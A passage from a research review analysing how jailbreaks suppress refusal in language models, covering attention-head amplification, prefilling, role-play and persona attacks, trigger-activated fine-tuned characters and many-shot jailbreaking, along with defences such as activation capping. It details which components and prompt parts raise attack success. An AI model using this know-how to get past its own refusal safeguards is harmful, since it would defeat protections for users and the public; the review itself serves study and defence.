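The paper describes the opposite swap, putting the jailbroken head's output into the refused run. A head with no effect would then leave the refused run unchanged and get the highest possible score, which can't be what Deng and colleagues intended. The formula makes sense if they patched the jailbroken run instead. Their next experiment tests the heads directly, so it doesn't depend on the direction of the swap.

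Averaged over 100 prompts, only a few heads in Llama-2 had large effects, especially in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27. Deng and colleagues set the outputs of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero, one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack success rate rose without it, and a continuation head if the rate fell. They then tested the opposite change by multiplying head outputs by a constant:

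h′ = w × h

The table gives the attack success rate in Llama-2 7B Chat on three sets of harmful requests, with w set to 5.

| Requests | No change | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26% | 16% | 63% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58% | 16% | 92% |

Amplifying a single continuation head was enough to raise the AdvBench figure to 53.9%.

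This is good evidence that a few heads can shift the outcome either way, but weaker evidence that the heads do what their names suggest, because Deng and colleagues named them for their effect on attack success. A head that wrote the refusal direction in reverse would pass the test for a continuation head even if it had nothing to do with continuing text, because zeroing it would make refusal more likely and amplifying it would make refusal less likely. Deng and colleagues didn't measure the refusal direction, so they can't rule this out.

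Multiplying a head's output by five may also produce activations that no normal input would. A related defence provides a partial control. For each word, Deng and colleagues ran the model once normally, once with safety heads amplified and once with continuation heads amplified, then combined the three sets of word scores:

combined = normal + α × (safety − continuation)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. On MaliciousInstruct, the correction cut attack success from 58% to 10% in Llama-2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5. With randomly chosen heads, the rates fell only to 53% and 67%. So the choice of heads matters, but because the method changes both sides at once, these results don't show how much each contributes.

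The safety heads also seem to function differently in the two models. Deng and colleagues used a test from Zhao and colleagues, in which the model answers "yes" if a request is harmful. Zeroing the safety heads in Llama-2 reduced the share of AdvBench requests it judged harmful from 89% to 51.5%. In Qwen2.5, zeroing them changed nothing, but amplifying them fivefold reduced the share from 97.1% to 44.6%, probably because the heads promote a declining answer, which in this test means "harmless". So in Llama-2, a jailbreak that weakened the safety heads might work partly by keeping the model from recognizing the harm.

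Deng and colleagues stopped every reply after 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, so their attack success rates could count a reply that began to help and refused in the next sentence. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the study covers only one kind of jailbreak. It doesn't cover role-play, whose components *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* examines, or prompts that require an answer letter, where other heads may compete with refusal.

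### When the attacker supplies the opening

Prefilling comes closer to holding the refusal signal fixed, because it doesn't change the projection onto the refusal direction up to the end of the prompt. It still removed nearly all refusals in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the same signal at that point can lead to refusal or compliance, depending on the text that follows.

To study what happens to the signal once the reply begins, Kwon blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the supplied opening. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies containing harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Refusal was 1% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, and 4% when Kwon blocked attention from later tokens to the opening. The opening therefore continues to affect the model during the first few tokens of the reply.

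Kwon then repeated the experiment on the model's base version, which had no safety training. Blocking attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In a 7B base model, blocking cut harmful content from 68% to 30%, while the control left it at 66%. A base model has no trained refusal for the opening to suppress, so its dependence on the opening must come from ordinary text continuation.

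This is the best internal evidence for the part of the hypothesis about continuing text. Safety training seems mainly to change what the model does when the opening loses its influence. The chat model shifted much more of the freed probability to refusing words than the base model did (0.24 against 0.03 on Kwon's measure). But in a chat model, a supplied opening could both encourage continuation and weaken refusal, and we can't tell from the base model whether it does.

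Another of Kwon's experiments restored far more refusals. Kwon averaged the model's states early in its replies to plain harmful requests, subtracted the average for prefilled replies, and added the difference during new attacks. Refusal returned on 74% of requests that Kwon hadn't used to calculate the difference, compared with 0% for a random vector of the same size. In Phi-3-mini, the figures were 69% and 2%. Qwen's refusal rate on harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

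This difference combines the two effects we want to separate. Adding it restores any refusal signal the attack removed, but also subtracts anything the attack added in favour of continuing, and either change could bring refusal back.

Adding the harm-related direction at a fixed strength restored refusal in 86% of cases after a very short opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a longer one that committed the model to a detailed answer. This fits competition between the model's aims, because the same push towards refusal would meet more resistance after the longer opening. However, Kwon fixed only the amount added, so if the longer opening had already lowered the harm-related signal further, the total signal would also have been lower.

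Most of these experiments used models with fewer than four billion parameters. Prefilling was less effective on the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, which still refused 24% of requests. Blocking attention to the opening didn't clearly restore refusals in that model.

### Finishing the sentence before refusing

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. The prompt hid the name of a weapon in a word puzzle and asked how to make one. The model solved the puzzle, wrote a sentence of instructions and then refused to continue.

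To trace how this happened, the researchers approximated the model's MLP layers with a network of 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They worked out which features contributed to each word, then tested their explanation by changing features in the original model.

The jailbreak initially worked because the model didn't recognize the harm, not because its aims were in competition. The model wrote the weapon's name letter by letter without first representing the whole word. Even then, it didn't connect the name with the request for instructions. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly activated a feature for making the weapon at that point, the model could refuse immediately.

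Once the model has restated the request in its own words, its tendency to refuse competes with its tendency to complete the explanation it has begun, according to Lindsey and colleagues. At that point, the features for making the weapon were at about 80% of their level on the plain request, but the chance of a direct refusal was only about 5%. A few words later, the model still avoided giving specific instructions in about 30% of continuations. After the next word, it almost always finished the sentence or clause before refusing.

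The researchers suspected that features marking the start of a new sentence let the model refuse. When they suppressed these features, the model kept complying. But when they also held the attention patterns fixed, it refused even more directly than before. Starting a new sentence therefore seems to affect refusal by changing attention, which their method doesn't trace.

This result comes from one prompt in one model, chosen because the method worked on it. Lindsey and colleagues say they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try. The result also has another possible explanation. The features at 80% represent a dangerous topic, which isn't the same as a signal to refuse. If a strong refusal signal forms only at the start of a sentence, the model kept going because that signal was weak, and no competing aim had to outweigh it.

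A related experiment suggests that the pressure to stay coherent can also help a refusal continue once it has begun. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a model that refused a disguised request for help making a weapon. When the researchers changed the request into a harmless question about detecting the weapon, the model still refused and wrongly described the question as a request to make it. When they suppressed refusal features partway through the model's sentence, the model described the question correctly. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary.

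So continuation may strengthen whichever kind of reply the model has started, including a refusal. This would help explain why Kwon's interventions worked only early in the reply. It is closer to the two-step explanation from Wei and colleagues than to one in which safety heads and continuation heads always oppose each other.

### Has anyone held the refusal signal fixed?

The closest observational evidence comes from He and colleagues, who found that adversarial suffixes activated the main agreement head in Llama-2 7B without weakening the main refusal head. The pattern was less clear in their other four models, where the refusal head stayed between 0.73 and 0.99 of its normal level and the agreement head reached between 0.60 and 1.00.

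One head doesn't carry the whole refusal signal, though, and an active agreement head doesn't determine the reply. An attack in which another model repeatedly rewrites the prompt also activated the agreement head in Llama-2 7B, but in He and colleagues' example of this attack, refusing words still scored highly in the last layers and no agreeing words appeared.

A direct test would amplify the continuation heads and then add back exactly the amount of refusal projection that the amplification removed, as in the earlier test for jailbreaks. The researcher would add it back at every layer, for the assistant-start tokens and the early reply. The reply would need the same words in both runs so that the researcher could match each token with its earlier projection.

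If amplifying the continuation heads still made Llama-2 much more likely to answer AdvBench prompts, continuation would have an effect that a weaker refusal signal doesn't explain. Otherwise, the continuation heads would be working through the refusal direction, and the competition explanation would mostly restate the strong account.

Nobody appears to have run this test. Kwon's prefilling experiments come closest, but the signal can still change once the reply begins. Even after a positive result, the researcher would have to check that the effect remains when projections onto the other directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are also held fixed, since the heads might weaken refusal along one of them.

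## Why do personas and role-play remove refusals?

In a persona jailbreak, the user tells a model to answer as someone else, and a role-play jailbreak usually adds a scene or a task for that character. HARC found that a persona lowered the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal intact, but that result doesn't explain how. One possible explanation is that the model's objectives conflict, since playing a role is an instruction like any other.

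Work from 2026 supports two more specific explanations. One is that role-play weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing. The other is that refusal belongs to the helpful assistant character that developers train a model to play, so a model playing another character no longer responds as the assistant would.

### Matched requests inside a role-play

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* is the most detailed study of the weakened link, which it calls the safety relay. It covers Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 400 from HarmBench and four role-plays. For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammar and type of output. The usual refusal direction has a weakness that this avoids, because it comes from comparing harmful requests with everyday instructions that differ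 in many ways besides harmfulness.

They ran both versions with and without each role-play. Without a role-play, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. The average refusal rate across the four role-plays was 10% or less in every case.

To see what had changed inside the models, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the request and, separately, over the assistant-start tokens. At each place they calculated a contrast, and then a score for how much of it survived the role-play:

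contrast = average on harmful requests − average on harmless counterparts

score = (role-play contrast · plain contrast) / (plain contrast · plain contrast)

A score of 1 means the difference between harmful and harmless requests is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it is left in that direction. For example, if the plain contrast is (0, 3, 4), its dot product with itself is 25. If role-play changes the contrast to (2, 0.3, 0.4), its dot product with the plain contrast is 2.5, so the score is 2.5/25 = 0.1.

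The table gives the scores on AdvBench, averaged over the last quarter of the layers. The ranges cover three models and exclude Qwen3, which didn't refuse any harmful requests in these role-plays and so had no refusals to compare.

| Where the study measured the score | Refusal lost | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| At the assistant-start tokens | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

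The models distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well at the request itself, whether or not they went on to refuse. The difference was much smaller where the reply begins, and smallest when the model complied. HarmBench showed the same pattern, with scores at the start of the reply of 0.17 to 0.25 when the models stopped refusing and 0.35 to 0.40 when they still refused. Successful role-plays therefore weaken the signal more than failed ones do, as the strong account predicts, although most of the drop also occurs when the role-play fails.

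Part of the high score at the request's tokens would appear whatever the mechanism, because in a transformer, text that comes after the request can't change the activations there. The plain prompts also included a short system message that the role-play prompts lacked. That difference can't explain the result in Gemma, which had no system message in either condition and still scored 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the assistant-start tokens when refusal was lost.

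The choice of layers is a more serious problem. In the last quarter of a model's layers, the activations just before the reply partly represent the reply's first words, which is why Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of layers. If the model is about to answer both the harmful request and its harmless counterpart, its activations for the two will be similar because it is about to write similar words. So the low score may be partly a result of the lost refusal rather than its cause.

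A low score is also ambiguous because it depends on the gap between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose their projections onto the plain contrast are normally 7 and 2. Role-play could lower the harmful projection to 2.5 or raise the harmless one to 6.5. Either change shrinks the gap from 5 to 0.5 and gives a score of 0.1, but only the drop to 2.5 weakens the signal on harmful requests.

There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. In part of the study, the models received the harmless counterparts inside a partial role-play, and the judge labelled between 32% and 43% of their answers as harmful. If the role-play itself leads a model towards harmful content, the harmless prompts inside it may register as harmful too. But three of the models refused at most about 2% of the harmless requests in a full role-play, which would be surprising if those requests carried a strong refusal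 signal.

### Adding back what role-play removes

The study's interventions are better evidence. One of them, which the study calls repair, adds the lost contrast to the assistant-start tokens at a single layer:

h′ = h + α × (plain contrast − role-play contrast)

With α at 1, this restores only the average loss. At the best settings, refusal returned in 100% of cases for every role-play in Llama, and in 71% to 100% of cases in Gemma and Qwen2.5. The most effective layers in Llama were about a third of the way through the model, early enough that the intervention probably did more than determine the first word.

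However, the best settings all used an α between 1.5 and 3, which adds back more than role-play removed. These results therefore show that the assistant-start tokens can control refusal during a role-play, but not that the loss measured there was enough to cause the jailbreak. The researchers also tested the repair on the same requests they had used to calculate the contrasts, and they describe this part of the work as exploratory. In Qwen3, which they tested only at α = 2.5, the repair raised refusal by 99 percentage points for one role-play and 0.2 points for another.

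The opposite test has a similar weakness. Subtracting the projection onto the plain contrast from plain harmful requests left up to 96.8% of them without a refusal. But the settings that worked best subtracted two to three times the projection, which reverses it instead of setting it to zero. In Qwen3, even subtracting two and a half times the projection lowered refusal on AdvBench by only 6.4 points.

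### Persona, scenario and instructions

A role-play has several parts, and any of them could remove the refusals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* divided each role-play into a persona, a scenario around the request, and instructions after it, then tested all eight combinations on 457 of the request pairs. The table gives averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

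| Parts present | Harmful help | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona, the scenario and the instructions each have little effect alone, the persona least of all, but they are far more effective in combination. With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the instructions raised harmful help by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by a further 12.4. Every combination in this test had the same system message policy, so the change of system message that complicates the earlier comparison doesn't affect these figures.

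These figures depend on labels from a language model, which marked about 16% of them as uncertain. If all the uncertain and ambiguous labels were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's 12.4-point increase could become a reduction. The two larger effects would shrink but remain positive.

The table also shows why refusal alone is an incomplete measure. The models refused about as often when given a persona and a scenario as when given a scenario and instructions, but they gave harmful help 15 points less often with the persona and scenario. Something other than the loss of refusal must account for this difference.

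The researchers then shifted the assistant-start activations towards their average for prompts lacking one of the parts, without changing the prompt itself. They calculated these shifts on one set of requests and tested them on another, so this is a better test than the repair. With no persona in the prompt, undoing the scenario's effect cut harmful help by 13 to 72 points across the four models, and undoing the instructions' effect cut it by 11 to 35. With a persona present, the results were much less consistent. Undoing the scenario's effect still cut harmful help by 68 points in Gemma but did nothing in Qwen3.

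The shifts that undo the scenario also made models refuse harmless requests, raising refusal of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The shift seems to push the model towards refusing any request, whereas an exact repair of the link between harm and refusal would have left harmless requests alone. This doesn't rule out that role-play weakens that link, because a single average shift applied to every prompt can't restore information about which requests are harmful.

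### Three attention heads in Llama

The researchers looked for the components of Llama-3.1 8B responsible for these effects, using one role-play without its persona. At the assistant-start tokens, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with the outputs the same heads gave for the same request without the scenario. Harmful help fell by 56.2 percentage points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing randomly chosen heads in the same layer didn't reproduce the drop.

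The reverse replacement had a smaller effect. Copying the heads' outputs from the prompt with the scenario into the prompt without it raised harmful help by 20.5 points. So in this setting the scenario's effect depends heavily on these heads, but they can't produce all of it by themselves.

Other components carried the effect of the instructions. Replacing the MLP output in layer 10 cut harmful help by 33.3 points, and replacing three attention heads in layer 12 cut it by 29.5. Role-play therefore acts through more than one component, even within a single model.

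It is less clear what the layer 15 heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish an instruction to carry out an activity from an instruction to analyse it. Copying the heads' outputs between prompts with these two instructions changed harmful help, but so did copying them between two wordings of the instruction to analyse. The researchers also looked for later components that pass the effect on, and found none that mattered more than the controls.

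The study therefore identifies components that influence the outcome, but not a pathway from recognised harm to refusal. It also doesn't show that the heads act by lowering the assistant-start contrast. Like the continuation heads that Deng and colleagues found in Llama-2, they could be weakening refusal, strengthening the tendency to answer, or both. The test was also not fully independent, because the same team had used 230 of the 258 test requests in earlier analyses, though none were used to choose the heads for this experiment.

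### The assistant as a character

The second explanation starts with how chat models are trained. A base model can continue text in the voice of almost any character, and later training teaches it to speak as one, the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B for a direction that tracks how far a model is acting as that character.

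They began with a list of 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and trickster. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A language model judged whether each reply was fully in character. They averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the replies, did the same for ordinary replies without a role, and subtracted:

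Assistant Axis = average for the default Assistant − average over fully played roles

This is the same kind of calculation that produces the refusal direction, but it compares characters instead of requests and uses the tokens in the reply instead of the tokens before it.

They also checked whether the axis reflects a real pattern in the roles or just the choice of what to subtract. They ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. At the middle layer, the leading direction closely resembled the axis (cosine similarity above 0.71 in all three models). The default Assistant was near one end of this direction, next to roles such as evaluator, while bards and ghosts were near the other. The roles lined up in nearly the same order in all three models.

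Much of this structure seems to exist before chat training. In Gemma, the base model's leading direction had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the chat model's. When Lu and colleagues steered base models towards the Assistant end, they more often described themselves as helpful professionals such as therapists and consultants. Chat training appears to have built the Assistant partly from human characters that the base model already represented, much as refusal training seems to have used an existing signal for harmful content.

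### Does leaving the Assistant cause harmful answers?

To test the axis on jailbreaks, Lu and colleagues took 1,100 pairs of a persona and a harmful question from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. The models gave harmful responses 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with the persona, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the question alone. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful responses much less common, while steering away from it made them slightly more common.

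Another experiment put the persona and the harmful request in separate turns of a conversation. The model first answered an unrelated question while playing one of the 275 roles, then received a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value. When the first reply was near the Assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

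Distance from the Assistant persona isn't enough to predict harm, though. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from it, but the demons gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues conclude that leaving the Assistant persona makes it possible for a model to take on harmful traits, and that the new character determines whether it does.

They also followed one conversation in which Qwen3 played a criminal character. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations drifted back to the Assistant's usual range. It had answered all the earlier harmful questions, but it then refused the next one in half of the attempts. One conversation is weak evidence, but if playing the character had suppressed refusals, we would expect them to return as the model left that character, even without a new safety instruction.

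### Activation capping

Steering adds the same amount to every activation, including those of a model that is already behaving as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore tried a more selective intervention called activation capping. With v as the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ as a threshold:

h′ = h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Despite its name, the method sets a floor of τ on the projection. If τ is 4 and an activation has a projection of 1, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 4. If the projection is already 6, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same.

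They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in their collection of role-played and ordinary replies. This was close to the default Assistant's average. The method worked only when they applied it to several layers at once. They chose 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama, all in the second half of the model.

Harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and performance did not drop on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same jailbreaks and benchmarks, so the benefit might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

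Capping is in one way a fairer test than the repair in the safety-relay study, because it only returns the model to a typical level. The result is good evidence that a model's position on the axis contributes to persona jailbreaks, but about two in five of the harmful responses remained. Either persona jailbreaks also work in some other way, or one direction doesn't capture everything that makes up the Assistant, a limitation that Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

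### Harmless answers instead of refusals

When steering towards the Assistant prevented a harmful response, the model usually answered the question harmlessly instead of refusing. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. For example, when Llama played an extremist who was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it recommended sabotage without steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators with steering.

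This outcome is hard to describe as more or less refusal, because the model complied in a sense both times but gave a different kind of help. It fits poorly with the strong account, which treats a jailbreak as moving a model along a scale from refusing to complying. A judge that only searches for refusal phrases would record two successful jailbreaks and miss the effect.

The choice of questions probably contributed to this result. Many of them have a sensible harmless answer, so the low rate of harmful responses without a persona doesn't mean the models normally refused. A plain request for malware leaves less room for a harmless answer, so steering towards the Assistant might produce refusals there.

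Even so, the result suggests that refusing is only one way the Assistant avoids doing harm. A persona can remove the others too. This may be why the safety-relay study found that role-plays that reduced refusal equally led to different amounts of harmful help.

### Characters learned in fine-tuning

A persona in a prompt may be better at removing refusals if the model has already learned a matching character. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to answer everyday questions, on subjects such as health and car maintenance, in an evil, sycophantic or fabricating character. They then gave the models harmful requests framed to suit that character, and counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained usable harmful help.

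These prompts succeeded 0% or 1% of the time on the original models and between 45% and 81% of the time on the fine-tuned ones. In another version of the experiment, the models learned to adopt the character only after a trigger phrase. They still refused between 92% and 97% of harmful requests without the trigger, but the attack succeeded between 44% and 95% of the time with the trigger and a matching prompt. A model can therefore keep its refusals in one character and lose them in another, which fits the idea that refusal is part of a character.

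Su and colleagues examined the models' internals using persona vectors, directions that track traits such as evil or sycophancy. In a version of Qwen2.5 14B trained on the evil character, successful jailbreaks strongly activated the evil vector, while plain harmful requests that failed left it near its usual level. In the model with a trigger, the vector became active only when the trigger was present.

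This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and the comparison favours its conclusion. The researchers averaged activations over the model's replies, so they measured successful jailbreaks while the model was writing harmful text and failed ones while it was refusing. Harmful text might activate an evil vector regardless of why the model wrote it. It would be more informative to subtract the vector during the jailbreak and check whether the model refused again. The results are also of little use for understanding ordinary chat models, because the same prompts almost never worked on them.

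### What each explanation predicts

If role-play only weakens the link from harm to refusal, restoring that link should bring back refusals, and role-play should have little effect on responses to harmless requests. If role-play instead changes the character the model plays, responses to harmless requests should change too, and the effects should depend on the character chosen. Restoring the Assistant character should then bring back whatever the Assistant would have said, whether or not that is a refusal.

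The harmless answers under steering and the difference between angels and demons both support the explanation that personas change the model's character. Models also often gave harmful content in answer to the harmless counterparts, which a missing refusal can't explain because nobody had requested harm. This last finding is shaky evidence, however, because nobody independently checked the counterparts and at least one was still harmful by mistake.

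A change of character could still explain the loss of refusals, even though the persona has little effect by itself, because a scenario may also draw a model away from the Assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features that move a model between the Assistant and a role-played persona, and suggests that some of the same machinery distinguishes the Assistant from a storyteller. If so, the division into persona, scenario and instructions doesn't isolate the effect of character. The safety-relay study also didn't measure how far its personas were from the Assistant.

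The two explanations are compatible. A model might turn recognised harm into refusal only while it is acting as the Assistant. Leaving that character would then weaken the signal at the assistant-start tokens, and the weaker signal would fail to trigger a refusal. Capping the Assistant Axis during the matched role-plays would test this directly. If the explanation is right, capping should raise the assistant-start score for harmful requests before the model writes anything.

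### Is the Assistant Axis the refusal direction under another name?

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports little overlap between the persona and refusal directions in two smaller models. At layer 20, their cosine similarity was −0.118 in Llama-3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5 7B, and it stayed between about −0.14 and 0.08 at every other layer listed. Comparisons with a random direction gave values below 0.045 in absolute value, so the small overlap in Llama is probably real. If the two directions were nearly the same, moving away from the Assistant would directly lower the refusal signal, and a change of character would add little to the strong account.

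The similarity is also negative, which contradicts a simple version of the strong account. Moving away from the Assistant slightly raises the projection onto the refusal direction, so in these models a persona can't remove refusal just by moving activations along the Assistant Axis at one layer. It could still do so indirectly, if the change of character causes later layers to write less of the refusal direction.

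As with Llorente-Saguer's harm directions, low similarity between the refusal direction and the Assistant Axis is weak evidence that they are independent, because Zhong and Li took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt and the Assistant Axis from replies.

Zhong and Li also built a direction for a compliant persona and added it to both models at layer 20. In Llama, refusal fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but more than half of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful. These were typically incoherent or off topic. In Qwen2.5, refusal fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. The persona direction was only weakly opposed to the refusal direction, with cosine similarities of −0.18 and −0.28, so adding it did more than subtract the refusal direction.

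When they removed the projection onto the persona direction two layers after adding it, refusal in Llama returned to 85.9%. Removing a random direction left it at 1.6%. Their headline figure of 96.8% comes from removing the persona direction at the same layer where they added it, which does little more than cancel the intervention.

Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction alongside the persona. Adding it at layer 14, before the persona, left refusal at 2.6%. Adding it afterwards, at layers 22 and 24, raised refusal to 65.5%. They infer that the model still computes refusal, but the persona stops it from expressing refusal in the later layers. If that also happens in real role-play, measurements in the middle layers could show a normal refusal signal even when the model goes on to comply, and the signal would appear to have been overridden.

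This inference calls for caution. The experiment used steering and no role-play prompts, and steering may have shifted the model's activations much more than a persona would. The compliant direction was derived from instructions that contrasted answering everything with withholding information and refusing, so by design it partly represents refusal. Adding the direction early may also have just broken the model. One judge rated 98% of the resulting replies unsafe, while another found almost no harmful information in them.

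## Why do many examples in the prompt make refusal less likely?

A many-shot jailbreak shows the model a long, made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, and ends with the request the attacker wants answered. Each made-up exchange is a "shot". Unlike a persona jailbreak, the prompt needn't tell the model to play a character. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the method worked on models from several companies, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered by Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. A classifier that agreed with human labels 98% of the time judged the responses.

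| Number of examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

### The power law

A success rate near zero hides any progress the attack is making, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability P that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. They found that it followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

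−log P = C × n^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly adding examples makes it more likely, and K is a floor that the left side can't fall below, however many examples are added. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes, with intercept log C and slope −α.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0. With one example, −log P is 8 and the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.03%. With 16 examples, −log P is 2 and the probability is 14%. The probability rises to 37% with 64 examples and 61% with 256.

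Anil and colleagues found curves of the same form on six harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, using the base model behind Claude 2.0. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaks rely on in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Larger models learned faster from the examples, which made them more vulnerable.

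However, the shape of the curve is weak evidence about how in-context learning works. Anil and colleagues show that a single attention head can produce a power law by averaging information from all the examples. The random error in an average shrinks as examples accumulate, so the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. Other curves also fit. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared four formulas on seven chat models and found that most differences in fit were not statistically significant.

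### What safety training changes

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the power law's intercept but did not flatten its slope. They got the same result when they trained models specifically on attacks with up to ten examples and tested them with up to 30. Training that changes only the intercept increases the number of examples an attacker needs but does not prevent the jailbreak. In the illustrative example, doubling C to 16 means that the attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach a probability of 37%. Halving α to 0.25 instead would raise the number to 4,096.

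Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a different result with Llama-3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. They also tested input sanitisation, where the company running the model removes the official role markers from the user's text, so a made-up conversation has to use imitations of them. The table compares results before and after fine-tuning, with sanitisation in place both times.

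| Test set | Slope before | Slope after | Intercept before | Intercept after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | 0.003 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At a slope of zero, extra examples no longer make the harmful answer more likely. Fine-tuning flattened the slope on every set and hardly changed the intercept. Anil and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Even without sanitisation, judges considered 97–100% of replies to 48-example insult attacks appropriate after fine-tuning, up from 3–4%.

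Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference arose because their training data included attacks with imitation role markers. Length may also matter, since their training attacks had up to 65 examples and their tests at most 48, whereas Anil and colleagues tested models on attacks three times as long as those in the targeted training. The flattened slope might not hold at several hundred examples, which wouldn't fit within Ackerman and Panickssery's 8,000-token limit. The retrained model could still learn a new task from harmless examples as well as before, so a defence need not damage in-context learning in general.

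### Drift, and the fine-tuning explanation

Neither study shows what the examples do to the refusal signal. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed between 1 and 16 harmful examples before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activation at the last token in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They plotted these activations in two dimensions, which they found by running principal component analysis on a separate mixture of harmful and harmless prompts.

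With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful prompts. With 16, they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the activations for 2, 4 and 8 examples fell in order between these two groups. Chen and colleagues call this activation drift. They explain it as implicit fine-tuning, meaning that harmful examples in a prompt change the model's processing the same way a brief round of training on them would, but only for that prompt.

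Their argument starts with real fine-tuning. Let θ stand for the model's weights and L₁ to L_N for its losses on the N harmful answers, where a lower loss means a more likely answer. One training step changes the weights to:

θ′ = θ − (η/N) × (∇L₁ + … + ∇L_N)

Each gradient ∇L gives the change in that loss as each weight changes, and η is a small step size. Changing the weights also changes the activation Z that the model computes for the request. For a small step, the change in Z is roughly the change in the weights multiplied by the sensitivity of Z to them:

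Z(θ′) ≈ Z(θ) − (η/N) × ∇Z · (∇L₁ + … + ∇L_N)

This is a first-order expansion because it ignores terms in η² and higher powers. For example, suppose the model has a single weight of 2 and Z is three times that weight, so Z is 6. If the average gradient is 2 and η is 0.1, the weight falls to 1.8 and Z falls to 5.4.

### What the expansion leaves unproved

The expansion is correct, but it describes a model whose weights have changed. In a many-shot jailbreak the weights stay the same and the prompt changes. To connect the two, Chen and colleagues would have to show that:

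Z(examples and request, θ) ≈ Z(request alone, θ′)

They instead define the activation after the examples as the activation under the new weights, so the derivation assumes the equivalence it is supposed to prove.

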